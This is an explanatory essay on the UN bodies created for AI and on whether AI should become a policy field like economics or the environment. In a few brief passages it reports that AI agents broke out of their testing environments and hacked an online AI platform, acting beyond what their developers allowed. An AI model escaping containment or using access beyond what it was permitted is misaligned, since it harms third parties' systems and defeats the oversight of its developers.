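# United Nations bodies for AI, and AI as a policy field like economics or the environment

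## How the United Nations creates a body, and which ones it has created for AI

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states, founded in 1945. Since 2015 it has set up several bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), including a research centre in The Hague, an office in its Secretariat, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly meeting where all member states discuss how to govern AI. These bodies reflect a broader view that AI should become a permanent field of policy with its own specialists, offices and international institutions, as economics and the environment already are. None of the bodies can order a government or a company to do anything, for reasons that long predate AI and lie in how the UN distributes power.

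Much of the debate concerns advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many different tasks, such as debugging software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Diplomats and companies often call advanced AI "frontier AI", which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the most advanced models currently available. A system that belongs to this category this year may drop out next year, so somebody has to keep deciding which systems any rule for advanced AI covers.

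An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts on its own towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. *AI explained*, a July 2026 UN News article by Dickinson, describes agents as able to plan tasks, write software and complete complex assignments with little or no human oversight. Agents can also do damage on other people's computers. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for open-source AI.

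### Who can decide what

The Charter, the treaty that founded the United Nations, gives every member state one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Most decisions need a simple majority of the states present and voting, but budget questions and a few others that the Charter lists as important need two thirds. The Assembly may discuss almost anything, but it can generally only make recommendations to states, so a government that votes for a resolution on AI and then ignores it breaks no law.

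The General Assembly has much more power inside the UN than over member states. It approves the UN's budget, divides the bill among the members, which are obliged to pay, and may set up any subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary. The same resolution can therefore be advice to the United States and China and an instruction to UN staff. This is why states can agree to create a panel or a meeting even when they cannot agree on rules for AI.

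Binding decisions come from the Security Council, and all UN members have agreed to carry them out. The Council can order members to cut economic relations or communications with a state, but only after it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Such an order needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting no.

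The veto matters more than usual for AI because the United States and China, which lead AI development, can each use it to block any binding Council decision on the subject. The United States has around three quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China around 15 percent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Dickinson reports, and companies in the two countries develop most of the advanced models. The Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, a briefing initiated by France, on 23 September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, who advises the White House on science, told the Council that talks between countries about AI must not turn into global control of it.

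The Secretariat is the UN's staff, led by Secretary-General António Guterres, who steps down at the end of 2026. It organises meetings and writes the reports that states ask for. A Secretary-General can also gather outside advisers without a vote by states.

Specialised agencies are separate organisations, each with its own founding treaty, governing body and budget. They include the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Agreements tie them to the UN, but the Assembly can only make recommendations about their administrative budgets. To create a new agency, the UN can start negotiations among the states concerned, which must then agree on a treaty and join it. Nobody has done this for AI, but existing agencies work on it within their own fields. ITU runs a yearly summit called AI for Good,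 and UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.

The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. In practice, a UN team that wanted to inspect a company's data centre would need the consent of the government of the country where the centre is located.

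### Mandate and money

A mandate is the written task and limits that member states give a UN body. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). A few phrases in the mandates it gave them determine most of what they can do.

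The preamble restricts both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, which excludes an AI system that an army uses for targeting. The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in a yearly report that has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". On a plain reading, its experts may tell governments that a safeguard fails, but not which law to pass. Nothing in the text entitles them to test a company's unreleased models or demand its records. The Dialogue is a "platform to discuss" that meets for at most two days a year.

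The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", meaning without a new budget. It also encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and publicly. One channel is the Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), a UN fund launched in 2023 that listed support for the Panel and the Dialogue among its plans for 2026. Donors can stop giving, and the private donors whom the resolution invites could include the companies whose products the Panel assesses. Publishing the contributions lets outsiders see such a conflict of interest but does not remove it.

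Panel members serve for three years. The Assembly may decide at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference.

### How AI reached the agenda

The Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, three months after one on autonomous weapons. The United States led the drafting, and the text passed without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China was one of the co-sponsors. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), covers only civilian AI and mostly "encourages" states to act. For instance, it encourages them to promote ways of testing AI systems for risks before deployment, in line with "their national priorities and circumstances".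 Its firmest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but the resolution appoints no one to check whether they do.

China led the next resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about helping poorer countries get the skills, infrastructure and technology they need to use AI. It also does not cover military AI. Its only concrete request to the UN is for a report by the Secretary-General, to be written "within existing resources".

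The Qatar Tribune took the two resolutions as a sign that rivals were cooperating on AI, and in a sense they were, since the United States and China each supported the other's text. But the same article shows how little the agreement required of either side. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The day it was adopted, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips, and called on Washington to lift such sanctions. Nothing in the resolution obliged Washington to do so. The two texts are decent evidence that the United States and China can agree on non-binding language about civilian AI, but very weak evidence that either would accept a limit on its own most capable systems.

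Military AI is handled separately, through its own Assembly resolutions and a group of government experts who discuss autonomous weapons under an existing arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

Meanwhile Guterres had assembled a group of outside advisers, the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). It began work in October 2023 with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, serving in a personal capacity. Its interim report of December 2023 set out seven functions that international institutions might perform, from regular scientific assessment up to monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses.

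*The United Nations’ role in international AI governance* (2024) summarises a workshop that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held with the Advisory Body in February 2024. Participants doubted that the UN could copy its climate panel for AI, because the evidence on AI changes much faster than the evidence on climate. They also noted that nobody had defined an AI incident, so it was unclear whether a self-driving car crash, for example, was a matter for AI authorities or transport authorities.

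The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, after more than 250 written submissions and 18 expert consultations. The report is more modest than the interim list. It drops emergency response and reduces incident monitoring to a proposal that states voluntarily share serious incidents. It leaves "harder functions", including verification and enforcement, for later, when the risks may have become more acute. The report describes itself as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse on every point.

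On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology annexed to a larger declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, states decided to establish a scientific panel and to start a global dialogue on AI governance. As an Assembly text, the Compact does not legally bind states, but this hardly mattered for the panel and the dialogue, because the Assembly could create both by itself. States then took eleven months to agree on the terms for the two.

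### What became of the seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. By early December 2026 they stood as follows.

1. A scientific panel: done. The Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The experts presented a preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported, and have since published shorter briefs, including one on capacity-building that the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* presents.
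2. A policy dialogue: done, at half the proposed frequency. The Advisory Body wanted two meetings a year and the Assembly agreed to one, first held on 6 and 7 July 2026. The voluntary sharing of incidents is not on the resolution's list of topics.
3. A standards exchange, with a register of definitions and of ways to measure AI systems: unclear. Resolution 79/325 does not create one. Nor does one appear among the initiatives that Guterres announced at the Dialogue, as listed by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. Other parts of the UN system may have taken up the work.
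4. A capacity development network: done, though only just. Centres from 19 countries and organisations make up the network, which started on 5 July 2026 according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), an account from the Chinese founding member. Shared courses and wider access to computing and data are the next steps, so most of the benefit has yet to arrive.
5. A global fund: announced. Guterres named a target of 3 billion dollars at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as UN Geneva (2026) reported, and Hickok and colleagues include the fund among the July initiatives. The possible sources in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* are all voluntary; they include bonds, and debt relief for countries that spend on AI skills instead. Whether anyone has paid in is unclear.
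6. A data framework, with common standards for the data that developers use to train AI: unclear. The March 2024 resolution urges states to share best practices on data, which falls well short of it.
7. An AI office in the Secretariat: done, with a wider remit. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (the Digital Office) replaced the Secretary-General's technology envoy in January 2025 and deals with digital technology in general.

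The results follow the Charter's division of powers fairly closely. The Assembly could create a panel, a meeting and an office by its own decision, and the network needed only willing institutions. A fund depends on contributions from others, and common standards and data rules would require governments and companies to change what they do, which the Assembly can only recommend.

| Body | Year | Who created it | What it may do | What it may not do |
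|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre in The Hague | 2015 | The UN's research institute on crime and justice | Research, train and advise | Make rules for states or companies |
| Advisory Body | 2023 (ended 2024) | Secretary-General | Analyse and recommend | Bind states or the UN |
| Digital Office | 2025 | General Assembly | Support UN work on AI and advise the Secretary-General | Regulate AI or command the specialised agencies |
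| Panel | 2025 (members appointed 2026) | General Assembly | Assess existing research on civilian AI | Prescribe policy or cover military AI |
| Dialogue | 2025 (first session 2026) | General Assembly | Bring states and others together to discuss civilian AI | Adopt binding rules or cover military AI |
| Capacity network | 2026 | Member centres, with the Digital Office | Train people and share resources | Regulate AI or oblige states to contribute |

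## How economics and the environment became fields that governments can manage

The UN bodies for AI mostly give advice, as do several of the offices that governments now use to deal with the economy and the environment. The US Council of Economic Advisers cannot set taxes, for example, and the UN Environment Programme cannot close factories. Much of these offices' influence comes from the statistics, trained specialists and more powerful ministries around them, which took decades to build up.

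A governable discipline is a subject that governments can steer because it meets four conditions:

- Officials, experts and critics agree, at least roughly, on what the subject is.
- Somebody measures it regularly, in a way that allows comparison between years and countries.
- A profession trains people in the subject, and governments hire them for that training.
- Permanent offices deal with it, both inside national governments and internationally.

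An academic discipline can do without some of these features. Astronomers agree on what they study, measure it very well and train for years, but governments do not control the stars. A topic of regulation needs even less. A city can keep its lifts safe with a rulebook and a few inspectors, without quarterly national statistics on the condition of lifts.

Here, a government can "steer" a subject if it can tell roughly where the subject is heading, has some tools for changing its course, and knows whose job it is to use them, even if the tools work badly.

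### The economy

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist at Columbia University, argues in *Economy*, a short essay on the word's history, that "the economy" took on its present meaning only in the 1930s and 1940s. Before then, "economy" usually appeared without "the" and meant careful management, for instance of a lord's estate. "The economy" now means all the production and exchange within a territory, seen as a single thing that experts can study and officials can administer.

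Mitra-Kahn (2011), in *Redefining the Economy*, dates the invention of the economy to the 1620s and treats the twentieth-century version, defined by gross domestic product (GDP), the usual figure for a country's output, as only the latest redefinition. Mitchell later traced the origin to the rise of the large corporation, and added in *Capitalizing on the Economy* that making the economy meant leaving things out of the calculation. Whichever date is right, measuring the economy did much to define it, and it seems unlikely that anyone agreed on a definition first.

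In 1932, three years into the Great Depression, the US senator Robert La Follette wanted more federal spending, but the government did not collect the information it needed to decide where to spend it. The Senate therefore directed the Commerce Department to report on national income for 1929 to 1931, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). Simon Kuznets, an economist at the private National Bureau of Economic Research, led the work. The Senate received the report, which had nearly 270 pages and more than 200 tables, in January 1934.

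The main difficulty in such a report is double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 100 dollars, the miller sells flour to a baker for 180, and the baker sells bread to households for 300. The three sales total 580 dollars, but that figure counts the wheat three times and the milling twice. Statisticians avoid this by summing each industry's value added, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis defines as the industry's output minus the goods and services it uses up in production.

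| | Sales | Bought from other businesses | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Miller | 180 | 100 | 80 |
| Baker | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Total | 580 | 280 | 300 |

The total of 300 dollars equals what households spend on bread. Leaving taxes aside, it also equals what the three businesses pay their workers, lenders and owners, plus what they keep. If the total drops to 270 the next year and prices have not changed, output has fallen by a tenth. A treasury official who knows nothing about flour can still respond, for example by cutting taxes.

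In *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) did this for the whole country and also subtracted the wear on machines and buildings. The income that Americans produced fell by 53 percent, from 83.0 billion dollars in 1929 to 39.4 billion in 1932. The income that businesses and other employers paid out fell by only 40 percent, from 81.1 to 48.9 billion, because businesses had saved 1.9 billion in 1929 but lost 9.5 billion in 1932. Part of the drop came from falling prices. Kuznets's rough correction for them suggests that incomes bought about a quarter less in 1932 than in 1929.

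The breakdowns were at least as useful as the totals. In basic industries such as mining and manufacturing, wages fell by 60 percent and salaries by 41 percent, so manual workers suffered more than office staff. Kuznets also cites estimates that combined public and private spending on relief for the poor rose from 85 million dollars in 1929 to 500 million in 1932, while yearly incomes fell by about 32 billion. Without these figures, a senator could have guessed that relief was too small but would have struggled to say by how much.

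Kuznets's estimates of national income depended on choices that others could have made differently. He left out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, about 2.7 billion dollars in 1930, because he thought owning a home was not quite taking part in the economy. A house therefore added to national income if its owners let it to neighbours, but not if they lived in it. Today's national accounts count the rent in both cases. Mitra-Kahn describes a larger defeat for Kuznets, in which the British economist John Maynard Keynes persuaded the Treasury in London to adopt a new definition of the economy, which then replaced the official American one despite Kuznets's loud protests.

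Countries could be compared only if their governments made the same choices. Western European states drew up a common system in 1952 to help plan American reconstruction aid, and the UN issued a similar one for the world in 1953. The United Nations' *Historic Versions of the System of National Accounts* traces the UN system to a 1947 report by a League of Nations committee under the British economist Richard Stone. The 1953 standard had six accounts and 12 tables, few enough for poorer countries to attempt. Statisticians have revised it several times since, most recently in 2025. The 1968 version, published during the Cold War, brought it closer to the separate system that communist countries used.

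Some of the offices that manage the economy are much older than the statistics they now use. The Bank of England dates from 1694, and kings had treasurers long before that. But central banks today set interest rates using figures for output, employment and prices, and employ economists to interpret them. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments in financial trouble and can require its members to report their national income.

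The United States created a government office for economists after the Second World War. In the *Employment Act of 1946*, Congress made it federal policy to promote "maximum employment, production, and purchasing power." The president had to report every year on the current level of each and the level that the policy required. The act also created a Council of Economic Advisers to help write the report. Its three members had to have training and experience that made them "exceptionally qualified" to interpret the economy. A committee of seven senators and seven representatives had to respond to the president's report by 1 May.

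The Act does not require anyone to spend money. According to Federal Reserve History's *Employment Act of 1946*, the final text dropped the claim that citizens have a right to a job, largely because some members of the House of Representatives found the original bill too radical. They were willing to accept an office and a yearly report. The UN's member states made a similar choice about AI in 2025, when they created a panel and a dialogue without accepting any limits on their own conduct.

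### The environment

The environment is a newer idea than the economy. Kaiser and Meyer, in *International Organizations and Environmental Protection in the Global Twentieth Century*, date the broad concept to the late 1960s. Until then, people in rich countries mostly discussed dirty air and water as a health problem and disappearing wildlife as a separate matter. Ecology, the study of how living things depend on one another and on their surroundings, gave people a reason to treat these as one subject, and bestsellers such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, brought that subject to a wide audience.

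Pollution also crossed borders. Britain and West Germany built tall chimneys to clean up the air at home, and westerly winds carried the acidic pollution to Scandinavia's lakes and forests. This helped persuade Sweden to put the environment on the international agenda, and the UN held its Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm in 1972. In preparation, 85 governments wrote reports on the state of their environment, and for most UN members this was the first systematic look at the subject.

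The Soviet bloc stayed away from the conference, ostensibly because the UN had not admitted East Germany. Governments of poorer countries argued that the rich ones had done most of the damage while industrialising and now wanted others to bear the cost. States more or less agreed on what they were trying to manage but disagreed deeply about who should pay for it, and they still set up an institution.

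The General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in December 1972 by 116 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record. *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation* (1972), the Assembly's resolution, set up a council of 58 states to review the condition of the world's environment and "recommend, as appropriate, policies." A "small secretariat" would coordinate the environmental work of other UN organisations, which the Assembly only invited to cooperate. The UN's regular budget paid for the council and the secretariat, but the programmes depended on a voluntary fund. The resolution left responsibility for action "primarily with Governments."

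UNEP therefore had no power to inspect, fine or make rules. Unlike the AI panel and dialogue, it started with a secretariat that had its own line in the UN's regular budget. Kaiser and Meyer write that UNEP became the focal point of global environmental politics, but that the coordinated action that followed was limited and only partly successful. Forty years after UNEP was founded, the General Assembly opened its governing council to all UN members.

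National environment ministries spread quickly around the same time. Kaiser and Meyer describe a first wave between 1970 and 1973, including Canada, France and the United Kingdom, and a second between 1982 and 1988, including Brazil, Finland and West Germany. Other countries set up separate agencies instead, as Sweden did in 1967 and the United States in 1970. Haas (1992) reports in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* that 118 countries established agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. This figure covers more than environment ministries because it includes natural resource agencies.

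Governments were creating ministries of every kind in those decades. According to Haas's figures, 70 independent countries had about 850 ministries around 1950, or roughly 12 each. By 1975, 140 countries had 2,500, or nearly 18 each. A new environment ministry in 1972 therefore reflected the general growth of governments as well as concern about the environment.

In *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century*, Frank, Hironaka and Schofer (2000) studied why countries adopted national parks, chapters of international environmental associations, memberships in intergovernmental environmental bodies, laws requiring environmental impact assessments, and environment ministries. They found that a global change in expectations explained the spread of all five better than domestic conditions such as pollution or wealth. Protecting the environment had become part of what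 a proper state was expected to do, and countries with dense ties to international organisations were especially likely to follow.

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *The Global Spread of Environmental Ministries*, find that becoming a democracy makes a country more open to such outside influence. Both results suggest some caution about counting ministries, since a government may create one because other governments have one, and then give it little to do.

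Governments measure the environment less well than the economy. National accounts can add bread to haircuts because both have prices. A government can count tons of sulphur dioxide, hectares of forest and lions, but it has no agreed way to add them up. If the air gets cleaner while the fish disappear, two ministers with good data can disagree about whether the environment has improved.

Environmental work also involves a wider mix of professions than economics does, including chemists, biologists, engineers and lawyers. Sometimes, though, economists take over. In 1970 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, became the first international organisation to set up an environment directorate. It initially staffed the directorate with economists from its other departments, and Kaiser and Meyer note that economic perspectives continued to dominate its work.

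### How experts change what governments want

Haas, a political scientist, argued that experts shape what governments want, as well as helping them get it. Chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are an example. A government cannot tell whether banning them is in its interest until scientists establish whether they destroy the ozone layer, how fast, and how that affects people.

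Haas calls the people who answer such questions an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act. They also agree on what causes the problem, and so on which policies might work, and they use the same standards for judging evidence. Finally, they work on a common policy project, presumably because they think it will make people better off.

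Networks of experts start to gain influence when leaders realize, often because of a crisis or a scientific discovery, that they do not understand a problem. Leaders ask specialists to explain its causes and likely consequences, then use the answers to work out their country's interests. If leaders in several countries listen to members of the same network, their governments may start to want compatible things, which makes an agreement easier. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can outlast the crisis. Many such posts existed in the US federal government, whose scientific and technical staff grew from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983.

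Haas and his co-authors tested the idea on cases such as nuclear arms control, whaling, food aid and the ozone layer. They tracked policymakers' beliefs over time and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. This is a sensible way to separate the experts' influence from that of ordinary politics, but a handful of cases cannot settle much. For example, the ozone treaty of 1987 has another well-known explanation. Manufacturers soon had a cheap substitute for chlorofluorocarbons, so a ban cost them little. Both explanations could be true, since somebody still had to establish that a substitute was necessary, but it is hard to say how much the experts would have achieved if the substitute had been expensive.

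Haas acknowledges that earlier studies of American policy had found only slight and passing influence by scientists, and that politics tends to decide when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps. In the same collection, G. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the British-American economic settlement after the Second World War suggests that expert agreement influenced policy only on matters removed from "the political whirl."

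It is also unclear how much the later research adds. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most of it for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Researchers who pick one case tend to pick an interesting one, and are less likely to study an expert network that everybody ignored. So although the literature gives good reason to think that experts can change what states want, it gives much less reason to think that this usually happens.

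### Electricity and the internet

Electricity changed factories, homes and hospitals, but few people would rank electricity policy alongside economic policy. Yet it seems to meet all four conditions. Everyone agrees on what electricity is, and meters measure it to the kilowatt-hour. Universities have trained electrical engineers since the 1880s. Most countries have an authority that supervises power companies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission, founded in 1906, writes international technical standards.

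The difference lies in how far each office's authority extends. A finance ministry has a say in what every other ministry spends, and an environment ministry, at least on paper, has a say in how farmers spray their crops and factories burn fuel. An electricity regulator deals with the supply of power and mostly not with its uses. Health authorities decide whether a hospital's X-ray machine is safe for patients, and the labour ministry deals with electric motors replacing workers. Kuznets's accounts similarly list electric light and power as just one of 38 industries, although many of the others ran on electricity.

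The condition about permanent offices should therefore also require the offices to deal with the subject wherever it comes up, including in fields that belong to other ministries. Otherwise the subject is a sector, however well governments measure and regulate it. Being a sector need not be a problem. Electricity, for example, became reasonably safe and very widespread without a ministry for everything that people do with it.

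The internet is harder to classify, mainly because people mean different things by it. To a network engineer, it is a system for moving data between computers. In this sense it has an agreed object, plenty of measurements, a profession and international institutions, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the technical standards, and ICANN, a non-profit that coordinates domain names. Governments play a fairly small part in both, so it is debatable whether they manage the internet even in this sense.

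Politicians often use "the internet" to mean whatever people do online, from buying shoes to spreading rumours about an election. Nobody measures all of that as one thing or trains for it as one profession. Police forces deal with online fraud, media regulators with broadcasts and competition authorities with dominant platforms. Some countries have created digital ministries to bring this work together, and the UN has convened a yearly Internet Governance Forum since 2006, though the forum only holds discussions. People can reasonably disagree about whether the internet is a governable discipline, because these offices exist but most of them control little.

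### What these institutions did not secure

Economics has the best statistics and the strongest institutions of any field discussed here, but economists have still made serious mistakes. Charles Ferguson, who directed a documentary on the 2008 financial crisis, lists several in a 2026 opinion piece on why policymakers are struggling to keep up with AI. American officials, including the economists Larry Summers and Alan Greenspan, supported repealing the law that separated investment banks from ordinary ones. They also blocked regulation of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and derivatives became a major cause of the crisis.

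Ferguson also accuses the profession of corruption. He says that in 2004 the investment bank Goldman Sachs persuaded Glenn Hubbard, then dean of Columbia Business School, to write an article with the bank's chief economist, William Dudley. In it, they argued that unregulated derivatives made the financial system safer. Dudley became president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009, the year after the crash.

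Ferguson's piece is a polemic, and he counts economists' failures without considering how many crises they helped prevent. He also discloses investments in many AI companies, which matters more for what he writes about AI than about 2008. But the Hubbard example points to a weakness of relying on a profession. Few outsiders could check an argument about derivatives, so a bank had good reason to want a respected economist's name on it.

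The environmental record is more obviously bad. Aklin and Urpelainen write that environment ministries spread during a period of "unprecedented environmental destruction." States had concluded almost 2,000 international environmental agreements by 2015, but the world kept warming. A country can therefore have the ministry, the experts and the treaties and still fail to protect the environment, though the damage might have been worse without them. Governments also tended to put economic policy first when the two conflicted. Kaiser and Meyer note that the oil crisis of 1973, one year after the Stockholm conference, left governments preoccupied with unemployment and deficits, and sometimes less willing to pay for environmental protection.

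The most direct evidence that a dedicated office can help comes from a study by Julian Limberg, Yves Steinebach and Jacob Nyrup, reported in King's College London's *Dedicated climate ministry helps deliver emissions cuts* (2024). The researchers followed 169 countries between 2000 and 2021, of which 38 set up a ministry for climate change. A year after the ministry opened, emissions per person were on average 0.36 tons lower than in countries without one, and after five years they were 1.06 tons lower. The two groups had not differed significantly in the five years before the ministry opened.

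That last comparison makes the result more credible, because it suggests that the countries with ministries were not already on a different path. A change of government could still explain the result, since a party that wins an election on climate change may create a ministry and also do many other things to cut emissions. The size of the effect is also a reason for some suspicion, because a ton is around a fifth of what the average person in the world emits in a year, which is a lot to get from reorganising a government. And the countries with ministries did not adopt significantly more climate policies, or broader ones.

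The researchers think a climate ministry works by making somebody responsible for pressing the energy, environment and industry ministries, which could otherwise each wait for the others to act. Kaiser and Meyer suspect that a separate field may have the opposite effect. Once the environment had its own ministry, it may have become harder to get other ministries to consider it in their everyday work. The climate study offers some evidence against this worry, but only for one environmental problem and over a few years. Climate ministries also may not last, since eight of the 38 countries that created one no longer had it by 2021.

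## The argument for making AI a policy field of its own

An AI ministry would have much less to work with than a climate ministry, which can hire from an established science and start with decades of emissions figures. Supporters still want governments to open AI ministries because they think early decisions about AI will be hard to reverse.

The idea goes back decades. Calo (2017), a law professor at the University of Washington, recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that when John F. Kennedy won the presidency in 1960, people urged him to hold a conference on robots and labour, and he declined. Later calls for a Federal Automation Commission also failed. Calo found no hearing on AI in either house of Congress before 2016.

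Today's version of the argument has four premises:

1. AI raises questions that no existing policy field owns.
2. Answering them takes knowledge that officials trained in other fields lack.
3. That knowledge is stable enough for people to measure AI and teach the subject.
4. Governments do better to gather the knowledge in dedicated offices than to spread it over existing ones.

Someone who rejects one of these claims can still accept a weaker conclusion. If the knowledge changes too fast to teach, a government might hire consultants when it needs them but could hardly build a profession. If existing offices can use the knowledge just as well, the government doesn't need an AI ministry, and the health ministry and the police should each recruit some AI specialists instead.

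Brundage and Bryson (2016) made an early and fairly complete argument for treating AI as its own policy field in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted the United States to create a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, an idea they took from Calo, who had proposed a commission for robotics alone. Stix (2021) discussed how governments should design new AI institutions in *Foundations for the future*, and Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) discussed the specialists and technical tools that such institutions would lack in *Position*.

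### Questions without an owner

In 2016, some prominent people thought AI policy was premature. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, said it was "much too early to think about regulation." Brundage and Bryson replied that governments already had an AI policy but did not call it that. Some rules dealt with AI directly, such as those for driverless cars. Others, including patent law and tax credits for research, affected AI while nominally dealing with something else. In fields such as education and urban planning, officials were planning for the next 20 years as if AI would not change anything.

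This is a good answer to the claim that AI policy is premature, but weaker support for a separate field. Existing bodies are already responsible for nearly all of these examples. Transport authorities deal with cars, patent offices with patents and education ministries with schools. If their officials ignore AI, the obvious remedy is to make them address it.

Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, takes roughly this view. In *Harvard Expert*, a 2026 interview in Harvard Magazine, he asks why governments should treat AI differently from other products. He wants governments to decide what the technology should be for, then set incentives and hold companies accountable, without writing separate rules for each kind of AI system.

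Lawyers had a similar argument about the internet 30 years ago. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that the subject made about as much sense as "the law of the horse." Courts decide many cases about horses, involving sales, kicks, racing licences and veterinary care. A student who read them all would learn a little about contracts and injuries without understanding either. Easterbrook (1996) argued in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* that even future horse traders should study the general rules, and that lawmakers should likewise develop sound intellectual property law before applying it to computer networks.

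Much of AI policy does look like the law of the horse, in that its questions belong to existing fields. A biased hiring program raises a question of discrimination law, and a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice raises a question of liability. Ramzanali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* extends this idea to the separate components of the AI industry. In cloud computing, for example, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two thirds of the market. Smaller AI developers depend on cloud computing, and the three companies can favour some customers over others. American lawmakers faced a comparable problem when railroads controlled 90 percent of coal transport, and they responded by regulating prices, which did not require a separate field of coal policy.

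Easterbrook's best-known critic was a former colleague at Chicago, Lawrence Lessig. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig 1999) centrally claims that four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, market prices and architecture, meaning the way people have built the physical world. Online, software takes the place of architecture. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child and refuse to sell him pornography, but a website in the 1990s could not tell. The law against selling to children had relied, without stating it, on sellers being able to see their customers. Once this was no longer true, lawmakers had to change either the law or the software.

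Lessig was defending a subject of study, and a subject can be worth studying without justifying a ministry. But his method helps sort AI questions by asking which facts existing laws assume without stating, and whether those facts still hold when AI is involved. Most still hold for a hiring program, since an employer chose to use it, but fewer hold for an AI agent. For example, laws against hacking generally require that a person meant to break in, and when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, it was at least unclear whether anyone did.

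Pascal makes an exception for the same case, as he is worried about "truly autonomous AI agents" and hopes that the Hugging Face episode was a wake-up call. So the premise seems false for most uses of AI, which other policy fields already cover, but true for a small group of questions about advanced AI. These include how to tell what a new model can do before anyone has used it, and who is responsible for an agent that acts against its developer's wishes.

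### What officials would need to know

When drivers reported that their Toyotas were accelerating on their own, the US Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate the cars' control systems. Brundage and Bryson use this case to illustrate that government experts were scattered across many agencies and were too few even in total. Calo adds that a government without its own experts either relies on what self-interested companies tell it or fails to decide.

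Reuel and colleagues give a more serious example. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand flight software in the Boeing 737 MAX and classified it as low-risk, so it avoided closer scrutiny. The software was later implicated in two crashes. A shortage of resources and pressure from industry also played a part. The example supports the need for knowledge more than the need for dedicated offices, because the agency was already a dedicated office with many engineers.

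Few AI specialists work for governments. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States took government jobs, while more than 65 percent went to companies and over 25 percent stayed in universities. The figures are old, but companies are probably still as eager to hire.

Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, thinks governments already listen to technologists too much. His evidence in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023) includes the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, where 22 of 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. These people know how AI systems work but have no special knowledge of copyright, schools or the labour market.

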